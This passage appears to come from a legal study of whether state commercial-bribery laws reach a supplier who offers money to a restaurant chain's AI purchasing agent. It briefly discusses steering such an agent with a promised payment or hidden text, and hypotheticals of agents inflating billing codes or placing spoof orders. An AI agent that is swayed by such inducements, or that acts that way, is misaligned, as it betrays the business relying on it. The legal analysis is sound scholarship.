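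Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the fullest case for treating software as a legal agent in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They wanted to use agency law to decide which contracts bind the user, what the user should be taken to know, and who pays when something goes wrong. They also thought that full legal personhood might eventually make sense, and wrote that once such agents hold significant executive power, nothing "would be gained by continuing to deny them legal personality" (quoted in Desai and Riedl, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026).

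This position is the most useful to a prosecutor who wants to call the carton software an agent. But its main purpose is to protect people who use or deal with software, and it would create a new difficulty in a bribery case. Agency law usually treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. The carton software read the supplier's promise, so the supplier could argue that the chain knew about the promise too and never objected. The rule has an exception for an agent who acts against the principal and intends solely to serve its own or someone else's purposes. That exception fits a bribed employee, but it is awkward to apply to software that may have no purposes in the relevant sense.

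Kolt suggests that one way to reconcile the two sides is to treat agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying agency law as software becomes more autonomous. This might work for contracts, where a court can divide losses after the fact, but it is less suitable for a crime, because the supplier would need to know before making its offer whether the chain's software was autonomous enough to count as an agent. Suppliers rarely know how a customer has set up its purchasing system.

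Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for identifying problems, and expressly does not examine whether that law applies to AI. On loyalty, Kolt starts from the Restatement's specific rules that an agent must not profit from the principal's transactions, support the other side, compete with the principal, or misuse the principal's property or confidential information. These rules respond mainly to human self-interest, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence of self-interest in AI agents. But an AI agent can still fail its user because the company that built it has its own interests.

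Kolt also explains why legal penalties do not deter software as they deter people. Programming an agent to care about its own money might make penalties work, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest agency law tries to prevent. If the carton agent were designed to build up the balance in its digital wallet, for example, a supplier would have something to offer it.

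Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often results from incompetence rather than bad motives. That could easily be true of the promise in the supplier's quotation. The software might have misread the $25,000 as a discount for the chain, in which case it was working to save its principal money but miscalculated. A human buyer who made that mistake would be careless, but would not have taken a bribe. Kolt's remedies target the people and companies that design, operate and use AI agents, so they don't require a finding that the software itself was disloyal.

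### Loyalty as a design requirement

Desai and Riedl go further in rejecting the idea that software can be a legal agent. They argue that it cannot have a consensual relationship with a human, so agency law applies only by analogy. They would still borrow the duty of loyalty as a training goal, adding it to the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers commonly train models for.

They illustrate the gap with a user who asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent pays $350, although another vendor sells the identical model for $300. In one version, the agent prefers the first vendor because that vendor has committed to ending animal cruelty, which matches values the agent learned in training. In the other, the agent's provider has a deal with the vendor, perhaps for a commission. In both versions, the agent stays within its budget and the user overpays by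 $50.

The difference between the two versions matters more for bribery than for Desai and Riedl's own purpose. Both agents would fail a loyalty test based only on purchases, but only the second version involves anything like a kickback, and even there the commission goes to the provider rather than the agent.

Desai and Riedl also found a structural obstacle to loyalty in OpenAI's February 2025 published rules for its models. Under those rules, a model gives the platform's and developer's instructions priority over the user's. In one example, a shop's assistant steers a customer who asks for a competitor's product back to the shop's own range. Desai and Riedl write that if such a model were an AI agent, it would legally be an agent of the company that deployed it. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that software cannot be a legal agent, but the practical point is sound, because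 a business can pay for an AI purchasing agent and still have its instructions rank below the provider's when the two conflict.

They worry mainly that companies would avoid responsibility by calling software an agent. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline liable. A provider that had taken the carton supplier's money would have the same incentive to blame the software.

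### Who is the agent when several companies give instructions?

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, argues that the comparison with a human agent is misleading. A human buyer has one employer and perhaps a private interest that conflicts with the employer's, whereas an AI agent takes rules from its model developer, host, provider and user. The paper concludes that it cannot give any one of them undivided loyalty.

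The paper rejects the idea that the software might instead be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to help with the principal's work, because a subagent must answer to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the appointing agent. Software has no assets to pay damages, and its developer's instructions can override the user's. That leaves the provider as the only plausible legal agent, with full responsibility for what the software does.

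Part of the argument about divided loyalty in *Agents Aren't Agents* is too broad. The paper warns that software loyal only to its user would carry out illegal orders, but the duty of loyalty has never required a human agent to commit crimes. Nor does a safety rule against helping with fraud stop the carton agent from buying the cheaper cartons. A commercial rule, such as an instruction to favour a supplier that pays the provider, does conflict with the chain's interests. The paper is more convincing about those arrangements. It treats a provider's undisclosed deal as an ordinary breach of the provider's own duty, as long as the provider is in fact the user's agent and has not narrowed that duty in its terms of service.

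Most of these proposals place the duty on people and companies. The clearest exceptions are Powell's case for personhood and the later stages of Chopra and White's theory, and both would require a change in the law. None of this scholarship gives a prosecutor good authority for saying that the carton software already owes the chain a duty of loyalty.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some state legislatures have instead denied AI legal personhood. Utah enacted House Bill 249 in 2024, which bars governmental bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers animals, land and bodies of water, because the bill was partly a response to campaigns for the legal rights of nature. Idaho had passed a similar ban in 2022, and in 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from the general definition of "person" in its code.

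Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is more detailed. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from owning property or serving as company officers. It would also make human owners, users and developers responsible for harm the systems cause. The bill had not passed by the end of 2025 and will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends on December 31, 2026, unless enacted first. A lawyer handling a case should check the bill's status and whether other states legislated in 2026.

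These laws make it harder to prosecute a supplier on the theory that it bribed the software itself. If a criminal statute requires the recipient to be a "person", a ban on AI personhood removes most of the remaining doubt that software is excluded, unless the state's penal code defines "person" differently. A statute that uses "agent" without defining it leaves slightly more room for the theory, but courts usually assume that legislators who use a common-law term intend its common-law meaning. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a copyright case, the US Supreme Court used the general law of agency to interpret "employee" in this way. Under the same approach, "agent" would have the Restatement's meaning, which requires a person.

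A defendant could also invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, although states differ in how far they apply it. The prosecution's case is not much stronger in states that have not banned AI personhood, because AI was not a legal person even before Utah enacted its ban, and it does not become one just because a state has no such law.

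The bans do not help a supplier that paid a human being or a company, because the employee who changes the carton agent's settings is a person in every state, and so is a provider organised as a company. The bans also do not stop a legislature from making it a crime to corrupt an automated purchasing decision. The law already punishes people for tampering with things that have no rights, including meters, ballots and business records.

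### A corrupted clerk or a rigged scale

A prosecutor can present the carton case in two ways. The first treats the software as a corrupted clerk: the chain gave it a buyer's job and relied on it to choose fairly, and the supplier offered it money to choose badly. This theory fits what the supplier was trying to do and would make the offer itself the crime, even if the supplier never paid. But it requires a court to find that software can be an agent or fiduciary, contrary to the Restatement and, in some states, to a statute.

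The second treats the software as a rigged scale. A shopkeeper who tampers with a scale cheats the customer who relies on it, even though the scale has no duty of loyalty. On this view, the carton agent is an instrument the chain used to compare suppliers, and the supplier made it give a false result. The offender is whoever interfered with it. There may also be a bribe, but only if a person or company took money to help.

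The rigged-scale analogy fits current law much better, and it works well for a hidden instruction or a false claim about a rival's cartons. It is harder to apply to the promise of $25,000. If the supplier meant to pay, its quotation contained nothing false, and the software may have processed every word correctly. A human clerk who accepted that offer would be guilty of taking a bribe, but it is hard to describe giving software accurate information as rigging it.

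## Applying state commercial-bribery statutes to a payment aimed at the software

A prosecutor who wants to treat the carton agent as a bribed clerk needs a criminal statute that covers software. The hard cases are version C of the purchase, in which the supplier pays $25,000 into a digital wallet that the agent can spend from, and version D, in which the supplier only promises the money in its quotation. In both, nobody at the restaurant chain or the provider asked for the money or knew about it, so the software is the only buyer that could have been bribed.

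States define the payer's crime differently, and the differences matter more when the buyer is an AI agent than when the buyer is human. New York punishes the person who makes the offer, whether or not the recipient does anything wrong. New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Colorado and Texas punish an offer only if accepting it would be a crime. California has its own definition of "employee" and requires an intent to injure or defraud someone.

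### New York: a benefit for "any employee, agent or fiduciary"

Section 180.00 of New York's Penal Law requires intent to influence the recipient's "conduct in relation to his employer's or principal's affairs". The supplier in version D had that intent if it wrote the promise to win the order. The supplier never paid, but an offer is enough. Whether it meant to pay probably doesn't matter either, since an empty promise can influence a buyer just as a sincere one can.

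In New York, the payer can also be guilty even if the recipient is not. *Commercial bribe receiving in the second degree* (New York State Senate), a separate section, covers the recipient's crime and requires an "agreement or understanding" that the benefit will influence the recipient. The payer's section has no such requirement, so a supplier who offers cash to an honest buyer commits the offence even if the buyer refuses. The carton software cannot make a corrupt agreement or stand trial, but neither fact is a defence for the supplier.

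The statute's list of recipients is hard to apply to software. The code's general definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions of terms of general use in this chapter* (2024), do not define "agent" or "fiduciary". They define "employee" only for two unrelated sections, where it means a person who works for pay. They define "person" as a human being and, "where appropriate", a corporation, partnership, association or government body.

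Section 180.00 does not state that the employee, agent or fiduciary must be a "person", so a prosecutor could argue that this definition does not settle the question. But "agent" appears between "employee" and "fiduciary", which both refer to people or companies that owe duties. A court that followed the Restatement would give "agent" the same kind of meaning.

Even if a court accepted that software can be an agent, the word "benefit" would be a further obstacle. New York defines it as a gain or advantage "to the beneficiary", including a gain to a third person that the beneficiary desires or consents to. The carton agent cannot own the $25,000, so it gains nothing from it. In version C, a prosecutor might argue under the third-person clause that the provider gained when the agent spent the balance on the provider's computing capacity, but would then have to prove that the software desired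 or consented to that gain.

In version D, the prosecutor can at least point out that the supplier described the money as a reward for the agent. A person who promises a human buyer a bribe that turns out to be undeliverable has still offered a bribe. But even if the promise had been good, the carton agent could not have gained from it, as a human buyer could.

### Whether the carton order would be a felony

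If a New York court did treat the software as an agent, the New York State Senate's *Commercial bribing in the first degree* (2014) would make the crime a felony where the benefit exceeded $1,000 and caused the principal more than $250 of economic harm. A benefit counts even if it is only offered, so the $25,000 meets the first threshold in both versions. The second threshold is also low compared with the chain's overpayment of 40 cents on each of 100,000 cartons, which totals $40,000.

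The harder element to prove is that the bribe caused the loss. In 2002, Judge Levine of New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered the case of a lawyer who had paid insurance adjusters to settle his clients' claims quickly. The lower courts had reasoned that a lawyer willing to give up part of his fee would have settled for that much less, so the insurer's loss equaled the kickback.

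The Court of Appeals rejected that shortcut and required the prosecution to prove a concrete loss that the insurer would have avoided without the corrupt deal. The loss of an employee's faithful service did not count. The prosecution failed on the count involving the insurer Commercial Union because its own witness testified that an honest adjuster would have refused to settle so early at any price.

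The supplier's willingness to pay $25,000 therefore doesn't prove that the chain lost that amount, or any amount. The chain has better evidence than the insurer did, because a rival had offered equivalent cartons at $10.00. A jury could readily infer that an honest human buyer would have taken the lower price. The carton agent is less predictable. In the invented replay, it bought the more expensive cartons in 31 of 100 runs without the promise and 78 of 100 with it.

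Repeated orders would strengthen the case considerably. Suppose that the supplier won the same order six times, with the same promise in each quotation. If the replay's rates are exact and the orders are independent, the chance that the promise changed none of them is at most

(31/78)⁶ ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4%. A single changed order costs the chain $40,000. A prosecutor could then prove a large enough loss without identifying which order caused it, provided the court allowed the six orders to count as one offence.

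### States where accepting the offer must be a crime

Many states based their commercial bribery laws on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Under section 224.8, a recipient commits a crime by taking a benefit "as consideration for knowingly violating or agreeing to violate a duty of fidelity" owed as an agent, employee, trustee, lawyer or holder of a similar position. The payer commits a crime by offering "any benefit the acceptance of which would be criminal".

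New Jersey's statute, in FindLaw's *Commercial Bribery and Breach of Duty to Act Disinterestedly*, and Colorado's, in Public.Law's *Commercial bribery and breach of duty to act disinterestedly*, follow this wording closely. Pennsylvania's, in FindLaw's *Commercial bribery and breach of duty to act disinterestedly*, applies only if the recipient takes the benefit on an "agreement or understanding" that it will influence the recipient's conduct. Texas's, in FindLaw's *Commercial Bribery*, is similar but covers "a person who is a fiduciary", and defines fiduciaries to include agents and employees.

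A payer in these states can be guilty even if nobody accepts. When an honest buyer refuses $25,000, the supplier has still offered a benefit that the buyer could not lawfully have taken. But the payer's offence requires a recipient who is capable of committing the crime of accepting. Software cannot commit crimes under current law, so the requirement is not met if the carton agent is the only recipient. To convict the payer, a judge would have to hold that software can commit a crime as well as be an "agent", and in Texas that it is also a person.

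A prosecutor might answer that "would be criminal" describes the type of benefit, not the particular recipient. On this reading, a secret $25,000 for a purchase order is the type of benefit that buyers may not accept, whether a person or software read the offer. The argument is weakest in Texas, where the acceptance must be one that "is an offense". It has a deeper problem everywhere, because whether a benefit is criminal to accept depends on who accepts it, and the same $25,000 is a rebate if the chain itself takes it.

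A legislature can write a bribery law to cover recipients who lack the necessary status, as New Jersey did for public bribery. In *State v. Jason M. O'Donnell*, the state's Supreme Court applied that law to candidates who take money and then lose the election, relying partly on a clause under which it is no defence that the recipient "was not qualified to act". The state's commercial bribery statute has no such clause. Even if it did, the prosecutor would still need a recipient who was a person, as the losing candidate was.

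The Model Penal Code's separate offence of solicitation, asking someone else to commit a crime, covers slightly more cases. A person who solicits a crime can't avoid liability on the ground that the person asked is legally irresponsible or immune from prosecution, so the offence would cover a supplier who tried to bribe a buyer with a severe mental illness. It doesn't cover a request to software, because the supplier must solicit "another person", which the Code defines to include human beings and, where relevant, companies and associations.

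The states with heavier penalties are therefore the hardest places to prosecute an offer that only software receives. An offer of $25,000 to a human buyer is a third-degree crime in New Jersey and a felony in Colorado and Texas. New York's basic offence is a misdemeanour, but its statute is easier to use when the offer goes only to software.

### The recipient's guilty mind

Even if a court were willing to treat the carton agent as capable of committing a crime, the prosecution would still have to prove, under a statute modeled on the Model Penal Code, that the agent knowingly violated a duty of fidelity. The Code defines knowledge of one's own conduct as awareness of its nature. A human buyer who takes $25,000 knows that the chain is relying on the buyer to choose honestly and that the money is payment for not doing so.

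*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) uses two hypothetical cases to explain why software is so hard to fit into this framework. ("Scienter" means a guilty state of mind.) In one, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise its receipts without breaking the law, and after some months the agent begins inflating billing codes. In the other, a trading agent learns from an outdated copy of the US Code and places orders it intends to cancel, a practice Congress explicitly outlawed in 2010.

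No human in either case knowingly committed the crime. Peterson and Nolette doubt that a court could find that the software had the required knowledge, because AI does not have intent in the conventional criminal sense. Even if a court treated the software as having intent, the system's opacity would make that intent difficult or impossible to prove.

The carton case, unlike theirs, has a culpable human, because the supplier wrote the promise to win the order. The software's state of mind matters only because some states define the supplier's crime by reference to the recipient's. Lowering the required mental state to negligence, one of the reforms Peterson and Nolette suggest, would therefore not solve the problem, because the prosecution would still lack a person who owed the chain a duty and broke it.

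Opacity is also less of an obstacle here than they suggest. A replay can show that the promise changed the choice, and the logs may include text comparing the money with the model's instructions. In Wang's auditing experiment, many models escalated when the client hinted at a job for the auditor, which suggests that some can recognise an improper inducement. But recognising one is different from knowingly betraying someone, and the software can't violate a duty of fidelity if it owes the chain none, whatever its logs contain.

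Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should be able to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. Legal intent, they say, has never simply described a person's state of mind. Juries infer it from conduct, contract law looks at outward behaviour, and courts convict companies, which have no minds.

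For bribery, this has the same problem as the electronic-agent statutes, because if the software's "acceptance" is the chain's own, the supplier has corrupted nobody. The provider could at least owe the chain a duty, but in versions C and D it knew nothing about the money. Gervais and Nay's approach helps identify someone to hold responsible for what an AI system did, but in the carton case the supplier is already a party who can answer for its own offer.

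### California: an intent to injure or defraud

California's offence applies to an "employee" who takes money in return for using "his or her position" to benefit the payer. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, current to January 2026, defines "employee" as an officer, director, agent, trustee, partner or employee. The prosecutor must again argue that "agent" includes software, although the rest of the list covers people and companies with positions of trust.

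This statute is less clear than those of the other states about whether the payer can be guilty when the recipient is not. It punishes anyone who offers or gives an employee money "under those circumstances", which could mean that the employee must also be acting corruptly. But the definition of "corruptly" separately covers the intent of a person who offers money, which suggests that the payer's own intent is enough and that an offer to an honest employee is still a crime. On that reading, the software's lack of a guilty mind would not protect the supplier, but the doubt about whether software is an "employee" still might.

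The supplier must specifically intend to injure or defraud someone. It could say that it meant the chain no harm and believed its cartons were worth an extra 4%. A prosecutor could instead rely on an intent to injure a competitor of the payer's employer, which also counts. If the supplier's sales manager wrote the promise so that the supplier would win the order over the cheaper one, the manager arguably meant to injure that rival. But every seller hopes to take business from rivals, so a court would probably want evidence of something beyond ordinary competition, such as an effort to hide the payment.

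The statute also excludes money that the recipient takes "in trust for the employer", which could cover the wallet in version C if the agent was holding the balance for the chain. It defines "employer" as an organisation or sole proprietorship, so a supplier that targeted an individual shopper's AI agent would fall outside the statute even if "agent" included software.

The table compares the six states. The last column covers the case where the supplier knew it was dealing with software and no person or company took the money as a bribe.

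| State | Who can be bribed | Does the payer's guilt depend on the recipient's? | Mental state | Thresholds | Likely result for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Employee, agent or fiduciary | No | Payer intends to influence the recipient's conduct | None for the misdemeanour; felony if benefit exceeds $1,000 and causes harm above $250 | Probably no offence in either; D is the more arguable |
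| New Jersey | Agent, partner, employee, fiduciary, professional adviser and others | Yes, acceptance must be criminal | Recipient knowingly violates a duty of fidelity or agrees to | No minimum; more serious above $1,000 and from $75,000 | No offence in either |
| Pennsylvania | Employee, agent or fiduciary | Yes, acceptance must be criminal | Recipient accepts on an agreement or understanding | None | No offence in either |
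| Colorado | Agent, employee, fiduciary, professional adviser and others | Yes, acceptance must be a felony | Recipient knowingly violates a duty of fidelity or agrees to | None | No offence in either |
| Texas | "A person who is a fiduciary", including an agent or employee | Yes, acceptance must be an offence | Recipient acts intentionally or knowingly, on an agreement or understanding | None | No offence in either |
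| California | Officer, director, agent, trustee, partner or employee | Unclear, probably not | Payer intends to injure or defraud an employer or competitor | Must exceed $250; possible state prison above $1,000 | Probably no offence in either; C is weaker if the chain owns the wallet |

New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Colorado also punish people who take money to influence a selection they present as disinterested, but that offence is aimed at businesses such as the provider.

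### A supplier that expects a human reader

Some suppliers will not know that software reads their quotations. Suppose the supplier in version D sends the message "there is $25,000 in this for you" to the chain's purchasing address, expecting a manager to open it. The agent reads it instead and places the order.

If the chain employs a purchasing manager, the supplier may already have committed the full offence under New York law. The supplier offered to confer a benefit on an employee, and the manager could have received the money. The defence would argue that an offer must reach its intended recipient, and that this one reached only a program. If a judge agreed, or if the chain had no human buyer, the prosecutor could charge an attempt instead.

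In New York, a person commits an attempt by engaging in conduct that "tends to effect the commission" of a crime while intending to commit it (Justia, *Attempt to commit a crime*, 2012). Factual or legal impossibility is no defense if the defendant could have committed the crime had the circumstances been as the defendant believed (New York State Senate, *Attempt to commit a crime; no defense*). *People v Mormile* (New York Courts) applied this rule to a defendant who wrongly believed that the victim was under 15. A supplier who wrongly believes that a human buyer is reading the offer makes the same type of mistake.

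New York grades an attempt lower than the completed crime. According to *New York State Law*, an online copy of the code, an attempted misdemeanour is a class B misdemeanour, and an attempt at the lowest class of felony is a class A misdemeanour. Felony commercial bribing is in that lowest class, but a prosecutor who charged an attempt at it would probably have to show that the supplier meant to cause the chain a loss, not just that it wanted the sale.

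Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, its attempt rule, also judges the payer by the circumstances as the payer believed them to be. In states that require a criminal acceptance, a similar rule fills the gap if the state has adopted one. If the supplier had been right, a human buyer would have taken money to betray the chain, and that acceptance would have been a crime. The Code's solicitation offence fits too, because it covers a message that never reaches the intended person if the sender meant it to. Unlike New York, the Code grades most attempts and solicitations as seriously as the completed crime.

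Many suppliers will be unsure whether a person or software reads their quotations. Under the Code, a person acts purposely towards a circumstance if they believe or hope that it exists, and a purpose still counts if it is conditional. A supplier who hoped to find a corruptible human, or who meant to bribe a human buyer if there was one, could therefore have the necessary purpose. States have adopted these provisions unevenly, so a prosecutor would need to check local law before relying on them.

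None of this helps a prosecutor against a supplier who knows that the buyer is software, because that supplier has made no mistake about the circumstances. It may believe that promising money to software is a crime, but that is a mistake about the law, and the impossibility rules do not make conduct criminal just because someone believes it is. Oddly, a supplier who misunderstands how the chain buys cartons faces a criminal charge, while one who deliberately exploits the software may not.

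Drafts that the supplier tested on a copy of the chain's agent would help prove its intent, but they would also defeat the attempt charge by showing that it expected software to read the promise. Text hidden from human readers would have the same effect. A prosecutor should therefore determine whether the supplier believed it was dealing with a person or software before choosing between the completed offence and an attempt.

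### Should "any agent" include software?

The argument for coverage is strongest in New York, where the supplier's conduct and purpose are the same whether a person or software reads the offer. The offence exists to protect businesses from secret payments that corrupt their decisions, and the chain needs that protection as much after it automates its buying as before. Levine traced the felony version to a concern that businesses would pass the cost of bribery on to consumers, and the chain can pass on the cost of overpriced cartons however it bought them. A comment on Guam's copy of the Model Penal Code offence, in PolicyRisk's *Bribery for Violation of Duty; Defined and Punished*, describes a similarly broad aim of keeping relations of special concern "secure from the corrupting influence of bribery".

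New York and California also instruct judges to read their penal codes generously. The New York State Senate's *Penal law not strictly construed* (2014) replaces strict construction with a reading based on the "fair import" of the words and the purposes of the law. Casemine's *California Penal Code* contains a nearly identical rule. These provisions weaken the rule of lenity in the two states whose statutes give prosecutors the most support. A prosecutor would add that the New York legislature wrote "any employee, agent or fiduciary" with no express exception for software.

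A statute that covers "any agent" reaches every agent, but it doesn't change what counts as one. The owner of a vending machine doesn't ordinarily call it an agent, even though it sells on the owner's behalf. A fair reading of "agent" can include an unpaid adviser or an informal representative, both of whom can owe a duty and take a bribe. To include software, a judge would have to accept an agent that can do neither, and also find that it received a "benefit" even though it cannot gain anything.

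The Model Penal Code section right after commercial bribery deals with rigged sporting contests. It punishes anyone who bribes a participant, and separately anyone who "tampers with any person, animal or thing". The drafters knew that a person could corrupt a contest by interfering with a horse or a piece of equipment, and they wrote words to cover it, but they included no equivalent in the commercial bribery section. This comparison is hard to dismiss in states that copied the commercial bribery section word for word. It carries less weight in New York, where the legislature did not.

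The other serious objection is lack of fair notice, which remains available even where a state has abandoned strict construction. New York's code lists "fair warning" among its general purposes (*New York State Law*), and the federal Constitution also requires criminal laws to make clear what they forbid. In *People v. Lee*, Vollack (1986) reversed a trial judge who had struck down Colorado's commercial bribery statute on its face. But a law that is valid in general can still fail to warn a particular defendant, and *Lee* was about human beings.

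Fair notice depends on what the statute covers, not on whether the defendant felt guilty. A prosecutor could reply that a supplier who secretly promises $25,000 to a customer's software can hardly be surprised to face a charge, which is persuasive as a moral point but does not show that the statute covers the payment. Honest suppliers would also find a broader reading difficult to apply. Many quotations offer a credit or bonus for a quick order, and an AI purchasing agent may be the only reader. If software could receive a bribe, the supplier would need to know whether a court would treat the credit as a discount for the business or a reward for its agent.

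The objections to the broad reading are stronger, even in New York. A judge there could adopt it without contradicting an express definition of "agent", but would still have to explain how the software benefited. A prosecutor with a New York case should first look for evidence that the supplier expected a human reader, or that some of the money reached a person.

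## When the payment goes to the company or employee behind the agent

In version A of the carton purchase, the supplier pays $25,000 to an employee of the restaurant chain, who then sets the chain's AI purchasing agent to prefer that supplier. This is ordinary commercial bribery, because the employee owes the chain a duty of loyalty and changing the software's settings is conduct in the chain's affairs. It is still bribery even though the software picks the supplier weeks later, as it would be if the employee had altered a price list that an honest colleague then followed.

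### What the employee controlled

When a human buyer takes a bribe, the buyer's authority to sign contracts usually shows what the payer was paying for. In the Tenth Circuit case *United States v. Gaudreau* (1989), Oscar Lee was an executive at the Public Service Company of Colorado who could approve contracts for its electrical production division. Prosecutors alleged that he agreed to take money for awarding them to certain suppliers. The employee in the carton case may have no such authority. An IT employee with the right login could redirect more of the chain's spending than the purchasing manager does, without signing an order.

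The prosecutor therefore needs the agent's access records, which should show whether the employee's account could edit supplier preferences, when the preference changed, and whether anyone else had to approve it. Shared logins are a common problem, since an entry for "purchasing admin" does not identify who made the change. The prosecutor may have to use messages with the supplier to identify that person. If a supervisor approved the change without knowing about the $25,000, the approval is no defence, because the supervisor did not agree to the payment.

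An employee who took the money but turned out to lack access to the agent may still be guilty. In New York, the offence is complete once the employee accepts a benefit on the understanding that it will influence their conduct. Colorado's offence covers an employee who takes money for "agreeing to violate" the duty of fidelity. Prosecutors would have a harder case in California, where the employee must take the money in return for using, or agreeing to use, their position. An employee whose job had nothing to do with purchasing or the software could argue that their position was of no use to the supplier.

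In Colorado, the prosecution must also prove that the recipient, in the Tenth Circuit's words, "knew his duty of fidelity and knew he was violating it". The indictment in that case, which Counsel Stack's *United States v. Lee* reproduces in part, relied on the utility's written conflict-of-interest policy. A similar policy at the restaurant chain would be useful evidence, especially if it mentioned software settings. If the policy covered only the award of contracts, the employee could argue that no one had ever said the duty applied to configuring software.

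The supplier might instead pay an engineer at the provider who can edit the agent's ranking rules and who hides the payment from everyone. That is also ordinary bribery, but the betrayed employer is the provider. A New York prosecutor could charge the misdemeanour without showing that the provider owed the chain anything. The felony would be difficult to prove because it requires economic harm to the engineer's employer or principal, and the chain, as the provider's customer, bore the $40,000 overpayment. The provider may also have lost money if it had to refund the chain.

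### When is the provider an agent?

In version B, the provider takes the $25,000 as a company, with its managers' approval, so no individual has betrayed the provider. The main bribery offence then applies only if the provider was the chain's agent or fiduciary. Selling someone a service does not create that relationship. A company that sells cash registers has to supply ones that work, but it can otherwise look after its own interests.

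Under one kind of contract, the provider licenses the software and keeps the servers running, while the chain's staff enter the suppliers and decide how much weight to give price. Under another, the chain describes what it needs, and the provider decides which suppliers to consider, how to rank them and when to order, in the chain's name and with the chain's money. The second provider looks much more like an agent, because the chain can tell it what to buy and when to stop, and it can commit the chain to contracts with other businesses, as many human agents do.

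Most products probably fall between the two. But in version B, the provider exercised discretion over at least this purchase by configuring the agent to favour the supplier, regardless of who controls the settings under the contract.

Many providers will have a clause saying that they are not the customer's agent. Under the Restatement, the parties' label is not decisive, and a court would look at what the provider did. The clause still has some value, because agency requires the provider's agreement to act for the chain, and the clause is evidence that it never agreed. A statement that the chain alone chooses its suppliers is a much better defence if it is true.

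The chain might also argue that it relied on the provider to choose honestly. Courts are generally reluctant to find a fiduciary relationship just because one business trusted another, since every customer relies on its suppliers to some extent. The argument is stronger if the provider encouraged the chain to stop comparing quotations itself, knew that it had stopped, and could see prices the chain could not.

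Some states' commercial bribery laws cover more kinds of recipients. New Jersey and Colorado include a "professional adviser", and Texas uses a similar phrase in its definition of a fiduciary, quoted in Casemine's *Tex. Pen. Code § 32.43*. These terms describe a provider that sells purchasing advice better than "agent" does. But they follow lawyers, physicians and accountants in the statutes, so a court might limit them to comparable professions.

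A long list of who counts as an agent also doesn't create the duty. Hawaii's statute has one of the broadest definitions of "agent", but the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §708-880* explains that the content of each duty comes from the common law and statutes that govern the relationship. The prosecutor therefore still has to find a source for the provider's duty to the chain.

Uncertainty about the provider's duty helps the provider in states that require a knowing violation. The Tenth Circuit found the question easy for a corporate officer, because the authorities were unanimous that an officer who takes bribes to compromise the company's interests breaches the duty of loyalty. There is no such agreement about providers of AI purchasing agents, which is partly why some scholars and drafters want to make them fiduciaries by statute or contract. In Colorado or New Jersey, the provider's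 managers might truthfully testify that their lawyers had told them they were only a vendor. The prosecution's best response would be emails about hiding the $25,000 from the chain. New York does not require proof that the recipient knew it was violating a duty, but the provider must still have been an agent or fiduciary.

A payment to the company that trained the underlying model is even more remote, because that company may have no contract with the chain and may not know the chain exists.

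### Providers that advertise impartial recommendations

The Model Penal Code's second commercial bribery offence does not depend on an agency relationship. It covers anyone who publicly claims to be in the business of making "disinterested selection, appraisal, or criticism" of goods or services and takes a benefit to influence that work. Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Colorado have adopted it. Hawaii covers the same people under the term "appraiser" (FindLaw, *Hawaii Revised Statutes Division 5. Crimes and Criminal Proceedings § 708-880*).

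The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary traces the offence to the "payola" scandals, in which disc jockeys took money to promote particular records, and to similar payments to film, theatre and music reviewers. It treats the offence partly as consumer protection, because such people sell "independence, neutrality, and expertness of judgment", and a secret payment means the customer doesn't get them.

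A provider of AI purchasing agents may well be selling the same thing. Suppose its website claims that its AI compares every supplier on price and quality, and that the company never takes money from suppliers. If it then accepts $25,000 to rank the more expensive cartons first, the offence fits closely. Because the provider wrote the ranking rule and advertised the comparison as the reason to buy the product, it would have only weak objections that the chain's agent made the selection or that its real business is software. Even if the chain makes the final selection, the ranking is the provider's own appraisal.

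The case is weaker when the advertising is vaguer. The slogan "Smarter purchasing with AI" contains no promise of neutrality, and any shop might promise "the best deal". Walmart's assistant Sparky recommends Walmart's own stock, so it would fall outside the offence unless Walmart presented it as independent. The provider must also have claimed impartiality to the public. If it did so only in a private meeting with the chain, the prosecutor would have to find the same promise in brochures, web pages or pitches to other customers.

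Pennsylvania and New Jersey cover a benefit taken "to influence" the selection, but Colorado's version, which Vollack quotes in *People v. Lee*, requires a benefit taken knowingly to "alter, modify, or change" it. A supplier that already ranks first and pays to stay there has arguably not paid for any change, so Colorado's offence might not cover a payment that the other two would.

The provider, unlike software, can commit a crime, so the supplier is also guilty in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Colorado. In Hawaii, it is enough that the payer intended to influence the appraiser. New Jersey and Colorado grade this offence the same as ordinary commercial bribery. FindLaw lists Pennsylvania's offence as a second-degree misdemeanour. Hawaii's is a felony when the benefit exceeds $1,000.

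Prosecutors seem to have made little use of this offence. A limited search found no reported decision applying it, though the search could easily have missed one. The defendants in *People v. Lee* and the Gaudreau case challenged the main offence and its "duty of fidelity", so neither court had to interpret the word "disinterested". New York's commercial bribery sections contain no similar offence. In the example of the New York chain's cartons, the offence could apply only if enough of the conduct took place in a state that has it, perhaps because the provider operates from New Jersey.

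### The Practice Fusion case

Federal prosecutors have already brought a case with much the same structure as version B. Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patients' health records. It earned money partly from drug makers, which paid it to create alerts that prompted doctors to consider a test or treatment for the patient they were seeing. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how the company sold one of these alerts to an opioid manufacturer. The manufacturer, identified only as "Pharma Co. X", was evidently Purdue Pharma, whose plea agreement with the department covers its payments to Practice Fusion.

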